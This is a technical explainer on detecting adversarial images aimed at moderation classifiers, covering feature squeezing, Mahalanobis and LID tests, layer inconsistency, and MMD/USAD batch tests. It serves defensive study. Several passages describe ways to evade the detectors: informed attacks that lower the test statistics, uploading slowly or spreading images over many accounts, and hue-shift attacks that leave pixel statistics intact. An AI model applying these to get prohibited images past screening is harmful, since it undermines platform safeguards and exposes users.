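One way to simplify an image is to reduce its colour depth. Reducing a value between 0 and 1 to i bits means multiplying it by 2^i − 1, rounding to the nearest whole number and dividing by 2^i − 1 again. Four bits leave 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0-to-255 scale, so every value from 111 to 127 becomes 119. The patch of sky in the previous section becomes a uniform 119 with or without the perturbation. But rounding can also enlarge a perturbation. The values 126 and 130 differ by 4, but they become 119 and 136, which differ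 by 17.

Xu and colleagues also use two kinds of smoothing. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated extreme values. Non-local smoothing averages patches that look alike, even if they are some distance apart.

The suspicion score is the L1 distance between the two predictions:

score = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the probability of label i before the change and qᵢ is its probability afterwards. The score ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier is completely confident in a different label each time. When the detector compares the image with several simplified copies, it uses the largest score.

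The table gives worked examples for three invented pictures on the example platform. The threshold is 1.14, roughly the value Xu and colleagues found for CIFAR-10.

| Picture | Allowed, nudity, violence: before blurring | After blurring | L1 distance | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean beach photograph | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.81, 0.17, 0.02 | 0.18 | No |
| Adversarial nude | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.18, 0.79, 0.03 | 1.48 | Yes |
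| Adversarial nude whose wrong label survives blurring | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.85, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.14 | No |

The last picture scores lower than the clean one. The threshold is also less sensitive than it may seem. Because probabilities add up to 1, the distance is twice the probability that moves between labels, so reaching the threshold of 1.14 requires 57% of the total probability to move. If a picture goes from 55% "allowed" and 42% "nudity" to 30% and 67%, its label changes but it scores only 0.50.

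Xu and colleagues set each threshold using only clean images, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 5%. They then tested the best combination of simplified copies on other images.

| Images | Successful attacks flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 8.33% |

On the example platform, a false-positive rate of 8.33% would send about 83,000 clean images a day to reviewers. A stricter threshold catches considerably fewer attacks. When the researchers lowered the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, the detector caught 61.88% of successful attacks. They used only about 50 test images for each attack, and the attackers did not know about the detector. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also describes the method as successful provided that attackers are unaware of it.

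The averages combine very different results for different attacks. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught between 98% and 100% of C&W images but only 55% of BIM images and 21% of FGSM images. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM make changes too large for mild smoothing to undo. The Fourier detector of Harder and colleagues did worse on C&W images than on FGSM and BIM images. An operator therefore has good reason to run both kinds of test, although their false alarms would add up.

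Feature squeezing also flagged 20% to 25% of failed attacks, well above the rate for clean images, so it could reveal an attacker who is still experimenting.

*Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations* (Nguyen, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to 38 operations: JPEG compression at 16 quality settings, ten changes of scale, eight small rotations and four blurs. For each operation, the method records whether each of the classifier's five most probable labels changes. A support vector machine then uses these 190 yes-or-no values to decide whether the image is adversarial.

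The detector's best accuracy was 94.20%, but 3,124 of the 3,724 test images were adversarial, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 83.9%. The training and test sets also contained the same kinds of attack. The results for individual operations are more informative. With compression at quality 80, the network ResNet-18 misclassified 52 BIM images, down from 531, and the compression caused errors on only 29 of 1,000 clean images. A 3-by-3 blur caused errors on 329 of the clean images, which makes it a poor choice for screening.

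Many platforms compress uploads anyway. If the classifier receives only the compressed copy, many of these attacks will fail before the detector runs. The remaining attacks will be those whose wrong label survives compression, so compressing the images again will probably reveal fewer of them than Nguyen and colleagues' figures suggest.

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* describes a second check for images whose wrong label is hard to change. The detector adds random noise and measures the L1 distance, as in feature squeezing. It also runs a standard attack on the incoming image and counts the steps needed to change its label. Clean photographs usually keep their labels under random noise but lose them within a few steps of a directed attack. An image altered to withstand noise tends to take many more steps, because its features lie further inside the region of the wrong class. The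 detector caught at least 49% of adversarial ImageNet images even when attackers knew about both checks, but its false-positive rate was 20%, which is far too high for most review queues.

### Measuring how far features lie from those of clean images

Three well-known tests compare an image's features with the features of clean images.

**Kernel density** measures how crowded the region around the new image's features is. The detector centres a small, smooth bump on each clean image's features and adds up the heights of the bumps at the new image's position. A low total means few clean images have similar features.

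Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows as the search radius increases. If doubling the radius takes in four times as many clean images, the dimension is 2, because 2² = 4. If it takes in eight times as many, the dimension is 3. Adversarial images tend to have higher values, because an attacker can push features in directions along which clean images hardly vary.

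The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the average of a class, allowing for how much clean images vary in each direction. In its squared form, the score is

D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

where f(x) is the image's list of features, μ_c is the average for clean images of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary within classes. The detector computes the distance to every class and keeps the smallest.

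In an invented example with two features that vary independently, clean frog images average 4 on the first feature, with a standard deviation of 2, and 1 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A clean frog at (7, 1.1) scores 3²/2² + 0.1²/0.2² = 2.5. An altered robin at (4.5, 2) scores 0.5²/2² + 1²/0.2², or about 25. By ordinary distance the robin is closer to the average frog, at 1.1 compared with 3.0, but it differs from that average mainly on the second feature, where clean frogs vary little. If the robin scores lower against another class, the detector uses that lower score.

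Kernel density works best on images whose features lie far from those of all the clean images, so its developers paired it with a measure of uncertainty. According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, the uncertainty measure is meant for adversarial images that lie close to a class. The detector runs the classifier several times, with different randomly chosen parts switched off each time. The predictions should stay much the same for a clean image and vary more for an adversarial one.

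All three tests measure distance from clean images, but Aldahdooh and colleagues classify the original versions as supervised, meaning they are also trained on known attacks. Relying on known attacks can be a serious weakness. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared several detectors in *A Few Large Shifts* and report that LID's AUC for PGD attacks against ImageNet was 98.09% when training included those attacks. When it did not, the AUC fell to 52.56%, which is close to guessing. For FGSM it fell only from 99.24% to 90.32%. An operator who knew only the results for familiar attacks could not have predicted that the AUC would fall so much further for PGD than for FGSM.

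### Statistics of convolutional filter outputs

Distance is also hard to interpret when an image has thousands of features. Li and Li (2016) point out in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* that almost every new image lies far from the training images in a space of 4,000 dimensions. They applied principal component analysis to a late layer of a VGG network to find where adversarial images differ, using 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs and 4,000 adversarial ones.

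Along the two highest-ranked components, the adversarial images lay in the middle of the clean ones and could not be separated from them, but along the lowest-ranked components, some lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a similar pattern in pixels, while this one is in the network's features.

Li and Li also found that the classifier's high confidence in the wrong label was misleading. The classifier gives each label a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A clean image had on average one label with a raw score above 20, while only about 1 in 100 adversarial images had any. The wrong label still got a high probability because the other labels' scores had fallen even further. With two labels, raw scores of 22 and 20 give the higher-scoring label a probability of 88%, while scores of 12 and 7 give it 99%. A confident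 prediction therefore doesn't justify exempting an image from screening.

A detector built on the low-ranked components was more than 99% accurate, but Li and Li abandoned it. Those components have almost no effect on the label, so an attacker who knew about the test could remove the trace it detects, and the classifier would still give the wrong label.

The detector uses the output of the network's convolutional filters. Each filter scans the image for a small pattern and produces a grid showing how strongly the pattern occurs at each position, so one image provides many measurements per filter. For every filter, the detector records the minimum, the maximum and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these measurements. It also adds a set of scaled principal component values for the layer.

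A cascade of support vector machines uses these statistics layer by layer. Each stage either clears an image as clean or sends it on to the next. In early experiments, the first stage cleared more than 80% of clean images and no adversarial ones. This saves work, but errors accumulate because the cascade catches an adversarial image only if every stage flags it. If each of five stages flags 98% of the adversarial images it receives, the whole cascade catches about 90%.

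Li and Li report that a detector trained on one attack also caught images from a very different attack, which used an evolutionary search and produced pictures that don't look natural. They say these pictures were easy to detect because of their unusual low-level statistics. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the detector would catch new attacks whose images look natural.

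### Checking whether the layers agree

The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* is based on how a perturbation grows inside the network. Yun and colleagues compared clean images with altered versions, layer by layer, in 12 combinations of dataset and network. They first measured how much ordinary changes such as cropping, flipping and random noise usually grow from each layer to the next, and set a limit for each step. Ordinary changes exceeded a limit in 3.6% of cases, and attacks did in 87.5%. In the attacked images, the largest jump between layers accounted for an average of about 70% of the total growth.

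The detector combines two scores to look for signs of such a jump in a single image, because a screen doesn't have the clean version to compare it with.

The recovery score checks the middle layers. Yun and colleagues train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last. If an attack has made the layers inconsistent, some reconstructions will be poor. The score is

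RT = (log n − H) × log(average error)

where n is the number of reconstructed layers. H is the entropy of the errors after softmax, which is highest, at log n, when the errors are all equal. In an invented case with three layers, errors of 1, 1 and 6 give a score of about 1.0. If the same total error were spread evenly, the score would be 0. The test thus responds to an error concentrated in a few layers and can miss one that affects all of them equally.

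The output score works more like feature squeezing. The detector learns up to six gentle image transformations that change a clean picture's features but leave its prediction stable. The score rises when a transformation changes the prediction a lot relative to the change in features.

To combine the two scores, the detector measures where each falls among the scores of clean images, in standard deviations, then squares both values and adds them. Unusually low scores therefore count as suspicious, as unusually high ones do. An image at −2 on one score and 0 on the other gets 4, the same as an image at 2 and 0.

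Yun and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the combined score had an AUC of 99.85% for FGSM, 99.99% for AutoAttack and 95.95% for Square, an attack that changes square patches without using the network's weights. On ImageNet, the AUC was 97.60% for FGSM, 99.99% for PGD and 91.19% for C&W. Another detector, BEYOND, which uses a separate pretrained network, did better on Square (99.27%) and C&W (95.46%).

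The rival is much larger, however. For a ResNet-110 classifier on CIFAR-10, the costs were as follows.

| Detector | Extra parameters | Size relative to the classifier | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer inconsistency | 2.59 million | 1.49 times | 0.491 billion |
| BEYOND | 20.62 million | 11.91 times | 0.715 billion |
| LNG, which compares an image with a graph of neighbours | 8.33 million | 4.81 times | 0.286 billion |

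In this test, the detector had about 1.5 times as many parameters as the classifier it protected, although the paper's title includes the phrase "minimal overhead". ResNet-110 is a small network, so the ratio may differ for other networks.

The detector needs only clean images for training, but they have to resemble the images it will screen. When the threshold was set on 5,000 clean images for a 5% false-positive rate, the rate on another 5,000 was 5.58%. A threshold set on images from one source flagged too many clean images of a sharply different kind, and resetting it on the new kind brought the rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36%. Yun and colleagues also report that detection falls steeply when an informed attacker targets the combined score.

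### How these tests compare with pixel tests

Unlike most pixel tests, the tests in this section need access to the classifier. They differ in how much access they need, and some require much more computation.

| Test | What it needs from the classifier | Known attacks in training? | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most pixel statistics | Nothing | Usually | Calculations on the pixels |
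| Feature squeezing | Probabilities for all labels | No | One classifier run per simplified copy |
| Nguyen and colleagues' 38 operations | Five most probable labels | Yes | 38 classifier runs |
| Kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis distance | Internal features | Yes, in the original versions | Comparison with stored images or class averages |
| Li and Li's filter statistics | Internal features | Yes | Up to one small classifier per convolutional layer |
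| Layer inconsistency | Internal features | No | Reconstructions, plus a classifier run per transformation |

A platform that buys moderation as a service may receive only labels and probabilities, in which case it can use feature squeezing but can't inspect the network's layers. Testing altered copies also requires many more classifier runs. Three simplified copies of each picture turn a million runs a day into four million, and 38 operations turn them into 39 million. A platform that runs its own network can use the internal tests, but it must refit them whenever it replaces the network.

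Access to the classifier does not guarantee better results on new attacks, as the FeatureLens comparison showed.

### Unrestricted attacks

The experiments on these tests provide little evidence on how well they detect attacks that change colour, texture or content. Xu and colleagues used eleven attacks, all of which limit or minimise a numerical measure of change. Yun and colleagues (2025) also used such attacks in their main experiments. Nguyen and colleagues included ADef, which deforms the picture instead of adding noise, but it fooled each network with at most four images, too few to show whether the detector works on them.

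The calculations suggest that blurring leaves a smooth tint almost unchanged, so the wrong label should usually survive. Reducing colour depth doesn't help much either. If an attacker adds 20 to every value in the patch of sky, four-bit rounding turns the patch into a uniform 136, compared with 119 for the original, so most of the tint remains. An operation that changes colour, such as converting to greyscale, would be more likely to disturb the attack. But it would also alter predictions for clean pictures in which colour matters, and an operator would have to measure how often.

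Tests of internal features have a better chance in principle, because they don't depend on how the attacker changed the pixels. A tint that makes a robin's features atypical of any class could raise the Mahalanobis distance as much as noise would. But an attacker with no numerical limit can also make larger changes, some of which may move the features into the middle of the wrong class. An unaltered photograph that the classifier mistakes for a frog will also pass these tests if its features look like those of an ordinary frog at every layer.

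## Testing a stream of images for a change in distribution

Fifty adversarial images may be unusual as a group even if each passes the single-image tests, because their features could be more scattered or more tightly bunched than those of fifty ordinary images. A two-sample test checks for such differences by comparing a window of recent images with a reference set of clean ones to see whether both could have come from the same distribution of images. If the difference is too large, the test flags the whole window but doesn't identify the images responsible.

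### How shuffling sets the threshold

The operator first chooses a statistic, which is a number that grows as the two sets become less alike. A permutation test then determines how large the number must be to count as suspicious:

1. Compute the statistic for the reference set and the window.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them and deal them into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the statistic for the new sets, and repeat the shuffle many times.
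4. Flag the window if its original value ranks in the top 5%.

If the window is clean, the original split is one of many equally likely ways to divide the same images, so it has at most a 5% chance of ranking that high, whatever statistic is used. The operator can therefore set the false-positive rate in advance, without examples of attacks.

For example, suppose four reference images score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some feature, and four recent images score 6, 7, 8 and 9. The averages differ by 5. There are 70 ways to split eight images into two sets of four, and only two give a difference that large: the original split and the same split with the sets swapped. Two in 70 is 2.9%, so the test flags the window.

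Larger sets have too many possible splits to try all of them. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) use 100 random shuffles and count the original split as one more. At the 5% level, they flag a window only if at most four shuffles equal or exceed its value.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

The most common statistic in this research is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two images are. In its squared form,

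MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are two images drawn separately from the first population, and y and y′ are two from the second. If the populations are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is 0.

Energy distance uses distances where MMD uses similarities:

energy distance = 2 × average |x − y| − average |x − x′| − average |y − y′|

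It is also 0 when the populations are the same, and it grows when images from different populations are further apart than images from the same population.

The kernel used in maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) determines which differences between distributions affect the result. Suppose a feature takes the values −1 and 1 equally often in clean images, and −3 and 3 equally often in adversarial ones. With the linear kernel k(x, y) = xy, MMD² is the squared difference between the two averages. Both averages are 0, so MMD² is 0. Comparing the variances, which are 1 and 9, shows a clear difference.

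A Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/b²), can also detect the difference, but how well it works depends on its width b.

| Comparison | Result for {−1, 1} and {−3, 3} |
|---|---|
| MMD², linear kernel | 0 |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel, b = 2 | 0.80 |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel, b = 20 | 0.001 |
| Energy distance | 2 |
| Squared difference between the variances | 64 |

We can't compare the sizes of these results, because shuffling gives each statistic its own threshold. However, the two Gaussian results show why the width matters. In theory, MMD with a Gaussian kernel is above 0 whenever two populations differ. But with b = 20, the value is so small that randomly shuffling 50 clean and 50 adversarial images together would often produce one as large.

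### The dispute over MMD

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial inputs must differ statistically from ordinary ones, because the classifier would label them correctly if they followed the distribution it had learned from its training data. They found that both maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and energy distance could distinguish the two. An MMD test computed directly on the inputs flagged adversarial sets of 10 to 100 inputs, and 50 were often enough.

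These experiments used handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data, but no photographs. The attacks included FGSM and another early method. The argument implies that a difference exists but puts no lower limit on its size, so the difference may be too small for a defender with a few hundred images to detect.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with their own C&W attack. They first confirmed that the test did not flag clean sets. It then failed to flag a set of 100 adversarial images, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with adversarial versions of all 10,000 test images. They had not adapted the attack to evade the test. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial images. Grosse and colleagues added a note to their paper acknowledging that attacks of this type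 defeat their approach, though the attacks require more computation.

Both results can be correct, because FGSM shifts every pixel by the maximum amount allowed, while the C&W attack changes the image as little as it can. The single-image pixel tests had the same difficulty with the C&W attack.

### Replacing pixels with the classifier's features

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 and attributed it to the way earlier researchers had used MMD. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels is a poor measure of whether two photographs are alike, and nobody had tuned its width for this task. Their version, called SAMMD (semantic-aware MMD), takes features from the classifier's second-to-last layer and uses the kernel

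k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀) · s(x, y) + ε₀] · q(x, y)

Here s is the similarity of the two images' features, q is the similarity of the images themselves, and ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1. The ε₀ term keeps the first factor above zero, so the statistic is 0 only if the two populations are the same. SAMMD uses one part of the images to set ε₀ and the widths of both similarities by maximising MMD² relative to its variability, then runs the test on the rest.

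Gao and colleagues compared SAMMD with six existing two-sample tests on six attacks, using sets of 500 images and changes of up to 8/255. SAMMD had the highest test power, the share of attacked sets a test detects. They also tried MMD on two of the measurements from the previous section, local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance, but ruled out both versions because each flagged far more than 5% of clean sets.

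Their third criticism of earlier work was that a permutation test assumes the images are independent. An attacker may make several adversarial images from one photograph, which will resemble each other. Clean images can have the same problem. If someone uploads 30 pictures of one wedding, they all land in the window, but shuffling scatters them across both sets. This makes the shuffled sets more alike than the original ones, so the test flags the window even though every picture is clean.

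SAMMD replaces shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies each image's contribution to the statistic by a random number that is correlated from one image to the next. The simulated values then vary about as much as the statistic would for related images, which gives a suitable threshold. In the experiments, this brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%.

Gao and colleagues also built an attack designed to fool the classifier and lower the test statistic at the same time. Only 61.34% of its images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack, and SAMMD still detected them. However, the researchers had to target a version of the test with fixed settings, because the real test tunes its settings on the images it is checking.

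### USAD's variance and covariance statistics

SAMMD works less well on small windows. Zhou and colleagues found that it flagged only 29.2% of windows of 10 adversarial images. They suggest that MMD mostly responds to shifts in the features' average, whereas attacks often change how spread out the features are and how they react to noise. Their method, USAD (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection), measures these two effects directly. Like SAMMD, it uses features from the classifier's second-to-last layer.

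The first statistic measures spread. For each set of images,

V = average k(x, x) − average k(x, x′)

which is an image's average similarity to itself minus its average similarity to other images in the set. With a linear kernel, V is the ordinary variance. Zhou and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, which gives every image a similarity of 1 to itself, so V is 1 minus the average similarity between different images. For the invented feature above, with b = 2, V is 0.32 for the clean images and 0.50 for the adversarial ones. The variance discrepancy is the squared difference between the V of the reference set and the V of the window. Squaring removes the sign, so the statistic also rises when the window's features are bunched too closely together.

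The second statistic measures sensitivity to noise. The detector makes 200 copies of each image and adds slight random noise, with a standard deviation of 1/255, to each copy. It runs the classifier on the copies and computes one covariance matrix per image, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. It compares the matrices from the window with those from the reference set, using the same formula as MMD. Zhou and colleagues expect the features of adversarial images to vary more under noise because many of these images lie close to the boundary between two classes. Unusually low variation would also count as a difference.

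USAD combines the two statistics into one score:

score = tᵀ Σ⁻¹ t

where t contains the two statistics and Σ records how they vary, separately and together, when both sets are clean. A value that is common in clean comparisons therefore adds little to the score, and two statistics that usually rise together don't count fully twice. A permutation test then sets the threshold.

### USAD's results

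The table gives the share of windows that each test flagged at the 5% level. The images came from CIFAR-10, and the attack was PGD with changes of up to 4/255. The last three columns are for windows of 50 images, some or all of which were clean.

| Test | 10 images, all adversarial | 50 images, all adversarial | 60% clean | 80% clean | All clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.832 | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
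| Covariance statistic | 0.486 | 1.000 | 0.142 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| Variance statistic | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.778 | 0.060 |
| USAD (both combined) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.350 | 0.038 |

The variance statistic alone reaches 1.000 with 10 images, which explains USAD's perfect result. It also does much better than the combination when 80% of the window is clean. At that proportion, the covariance statistic flags adversarial windows about as often as clean ones, so it probably adds mostly noise.

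The tests rank differently when the attacker knows which one is in use. Zhou and colleagues modified PGD to raise the classifier's error while lowering whichever statistic the defender used.

| Test | 10 images, ordinary PGD | 10 images, informed attacker | 50 images, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance statistic | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.614 |
| Covariance statistic | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.914 |
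| USAD (both combined) | 1.000 | 0.818 | 1.000 |

The variance statistic loses most of its power, while the combination still has a power of 0.818 with 10 images and 0.998 with 20. The main reason to combine the two statistics is that the attacker has to lower both at once. An operator could also run the variance test separately to catch diluted attacks, but each test would then need a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

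The informed attack was fairly weak, however. It took only five steps, and its objective subtracted the statistic from the classifier's error without adjusting the balance between them. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious objective often makes a defence look much stronger than it is. A longer, better-tuned attack could reduce the test's power below 0.818.

Smaller perturbations are harder to detect even when the attacker ignores the test. With 50 CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation limit of 1/255, USAD's power ranged from 0.219 for BIM to 0.810 for FGSM. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier and the same limit, it ranged from 0.135 for FGSM to 0.748 for AutoAttack. At a limit of 4/255, power was at least 0.966 for all five attacks on both datasets.

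Some of the figures also vary between experiments. SAMMD's power against 50 PGD images at 4/255 is 0.832 in one comparison and 0.562 in another with the same network and dataset. USAD outperformed SAMMD in both, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

USAD also detected images that the attacker built against a different network from the one supplying the features. At 4/255, it flagged every window of 50 images in these tests, even when the images were made against a Swin Transformer, whose design differs considerably from the defender's ResNet-18. SAMMD flagged only 36.5% of the AutoAttack windows made that way.

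Zhou and colleagues report tests only of restricted image attacks, which limit the maximum change per pixel, the overall size of the change, the sum of the changes or the number of pixels changed. In principle, a batch test could detect an unrestricted change, such as a tint, that single-image tests miss. If every tinted image ended up near the centre of the "allowed" class, the window's features would be bunched too tightly and the variance statistic would rise. But an attacker with no numerical limit has more ways to choose images whose features are spread like those of clean ones, and no result shows how often that would succeed.

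### Clean windows that differ from the reference set

A two-sample test detects a change in distribution, whatever caused it. Zhou and colleagues point out that an innocent change can also set off their test if it affects the spread of the features or how they respond to noise. A platform may receive thousands of similar pictures of one stadium during a football final. A popular new filter or a change in which countries' users are awake could have a comparable effect. The permutation test guarantees a 5% false-positive rate only for clean windows that come from the same distribution as the reference set, and windows affected by these changes would come from a different one.

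The researchers tried one innocent shift and found that its batches were still easy to separate from adversarial ones using the two statistics. An operator might therefore be able to add a second rule to distinguish the two kinds of change. Without such a rule, the basic test may flag both.

An operator can reduce these false alarms by refreshing the reference set with recent uploads, but these may include unnoticed attacks, which would make later attacks seem normal. A safer option is to have people check the reference images first, which is practical because the sets are small. Zhou and colleagues used 100 reference images in several experiments.

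USAD relies on ordinary shuffling, so related images can also raise its false-positive rate. The researchers measured the rate on images drawn at random from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which are much less closely related than the photos in a holiday album. An operator would have to measure the rate again on real uploads, ordered and grouped as the test will receive them.

USAD also needs access to the classifier's internal features, and it runs the classifier on 200 noisy copies of each image. For a million uploads a day, that would mean 200 million extra runs. The variance statistic needs no extra runs because it uses features the classifier has already computed. On ImageNet, it took 0.015 seconds per window of 50 images, compared with 0.772 seconds for USAD.

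### Windows of 50 on the example platform

The example platform receives 1,000,000 images a day, or 20,000 windows of 50. Almost all of these windows are entirely clean. At the 5% level, the test would flag about 1,000 clean windows a day by chance, or about 50,000 images.

The day's 100 adversarial images average 0.005 per window, so if they are evenly spread, each one shares a window with 49 clean images and makes up 2% of it. Zhou and colleagues found that USAD and the MMD tests all had limited power when adversarial images made up 1% to 2% of a window, even at 8/255. If the test flags these windows no more often than clean ones, the flagged windows will contain about five of the 100 adversarial images among 50,000 images in total. That is 1 in 10,000, the same proportion as in all the platform's traffic, so reviewers would do just as well with windows picked at random.

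A stricter significance level reduces false alarms but doesn't make attacks easier to find. At 0.1%, the test would flag about 20 clean windows a day. It would also need at least 999 shuffles, because with 100 the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 1%.

Longer windows increase the test's power, but the size of the reference set limits the gain. When 10% of the images were adversarial, USAD's power rose from 0.650 with windows of 50 to 0.961 with windows of 1,000. For n reference images and a window of m, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m). With 100 reference images, this is 33 for a window of 50 and 91 for a window of 1,000, and it cannot exceed 100 however long the window is.

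Zhou and colleagues calculate that halving the share of adversarial images requires about four times the effective sample size. The share on the example platform is 0.01%, which is 1,000 times smaller than 10%, so the operator would need an effective sample size about a million times larger than 33 to get the same power of 0.650. By this rough extrapolation, the reference set and the window would each need roughly 67 million images, or more than two months of uploads. Ordinary changes in what people post over two months would almost certainly be larger than the effect of the attacks.

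### Attacks that arrive together

The calculation changes if one account uploads all 100 adversarial images and the platform tests each account's uploads separately. The adversarial images then fill two windows completely, and USAD should flag both if the images resemble the PGD images at 4/255.

Windows filled in order of arrival rarely have this advantage. At a million images a day, 50 uploads arrive in about 4.3 seconds, so an attacker would have to send 10 images in that time to make up even 20% of a window. With 20% of the window adversarial, USAD's power was 0.350 and the variance statistic's was 0.778. An informed attacker could avoid both tests by uploading slowly, without altering the images further.

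If the operator groups images by account, someone who posts only pictures of cats will differ from the general reference set in every window. The operator could compare each account with its own earlier uploads, but new accounts have none. An attacker can also spread 100 adversarial images over 100 accounts, so that each account's test includes only one.

Testing images in groups works better when a known source sends many of them. Gao and colleagues describe a company that hires outside workers to supply labelled pictures of a factory, while a competitor pays some of them to include adversarial ones. The company can test each worker's delivery as a batch, then reject or inspect it before using the pictures. It has time to collect large batches, and a dishonest worker who mixes in more normal pictures to avoid detection also delivers fewer adversarial ones.

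The frames of a video can also be tested as a batch, since an attack may alter many of them. Zhou and colleagues attacked 65 videos of people applying eye make-up or doing archery, then compared 40-frame clips with clean frames from the same activity. They detected 81.5% of the attacks, with no false alarms. A platform wouldn't know the activity in advance, so it would need another way to find suitable reference frames.

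Attackers who can't see inside the classifier may also produce a batch without meaning to. Square, for example, tries many altered versions of a picture and keeps the changes that move the classifier's scores toward the result the attacker wants. If the attacker runs these trials on the platform, the account uploads a series of closely related images. A test on that account's uploads might flag the series before the attacker finds a version that works. The published experiments mostly test finished adversarial images, so they don't show how early the series would be flagged.

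When a batch test flags a window, the operator has to decide what to do with its 50 images. Zhou and colleagues suggest slowing uploads from the source, running detectors that need more computation, or sending the traffic to a human reviewer. Their statistics can also be split into a contribution from each image, so a reviewer could start with the images that raised the score most. However, the 5% guarantee applies only to the window as a whole, and a high-ranking image may be clean.

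Batch tests offer no protection against an impostor who submits a single altered passport portrait, or against a single altered scan in a hospital's daily intake. In both cases one adversarial image is enough for the attack, and the other images in the window come from people uninvolved in it.

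## How attackers keep adversarial images looking natural

An attacker who expects a screen looks for a change that misleads the classifier and that a photographer, an editing program or the scene itself could also have produced. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, wrote the aim as a search for an image x* such that

Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

where x is the clean image, Ω is what a person recognises in a picture and F is the classifier's label. These conditions put no limit on the size of the change. They don't require a natural look either, since people recognise a bright green horse as a horse. Researchers add that requirement in different ways, and they use the word "natural" for three different things.

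### Three meanings of "natural"

An adversarial image may be so close to the original that someone comparing the two sees little difference. It may look plausible to a viewer who sees only the altered version. Or it may be ordinary enough statistically that it gets typical scores on statistical tests.

An image often has some of these properties but not others. If software turns a red car blue, the picture is far from the original but entirely plausible. Noise of 4 steps out of 255 leaves a picture close to the original, but a pixel test may flag it. A smooth green tint on a face looks wrong to everyone but may hardly affect a pixel test.

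Researchers measure the properties with different tools. For closeness, many use the colour difference ΔE, which is the distance between two colours in Lab, a colour space with one axis for lightness (L) and two for colour (a and b):

ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

If a pixel's lightness stays at 60 while a goes from 10 to 22 and b from 20 to 36, the colour difference ΔE is √(144 + 256) = 20. People can usually only just see a difference of about 2 when the colours are side by side. To measure plausibility, researchers often use NIMA, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a photograph's quality. NIQE, which compares a picture's natural scene statistics with those of undistorted photographs, comes closest to measuring how statistically ordinary a picture is.

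### Shifting every hue by the same amount

Hosseini and Poovendran describe each pixel by its hue (its position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). Their attack shifts every pixel's hue by the same random amount and every pixel's saturation by another, and repeats this with new random amounts until the image's label changes. It starts with small saturation shifts because nearly grey or very vivid pictures look less natural.

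On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the accuracy of the network VGG16 from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the images, the first random hue shift was enough to fool the network. The accuracy of a network hardened against small perturbations fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training on colour-shifted pictures raised accuracy under attack to 69.1%, but Hosseini and Poovendran expected that network to remain vulnerable to other kinds of change.

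The attack succeeds much less often when the attacker needs one particular wrong label, such as "allowed" for a prohibited picture. In that case, it succeeded for 35.4% of CIFAR-10 images, which have ten possible labels. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) reports a success rate of only 1.2%.

The attack preserves shapes because it doesn't change any pixel's HSV value. But value is a poor measure of how bright a pixel looks. For example, rotating the hue of a dark blue pixel (0, 0, 200) by 180 degrees gives yellow (200, 200, 0), which has the same value but looks far brighter. The attack can therefore make shading look wrong as well as colour.

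A hue shift leaves most pixel statistics unchanged. Rotating hues by exactly one third of the colour wheel, for example, only moves the red channel's values to green, green's to blue and blue's to red. Each set of values keeps the same Fourier magnitudes and the same differences between neighbouring pixels.

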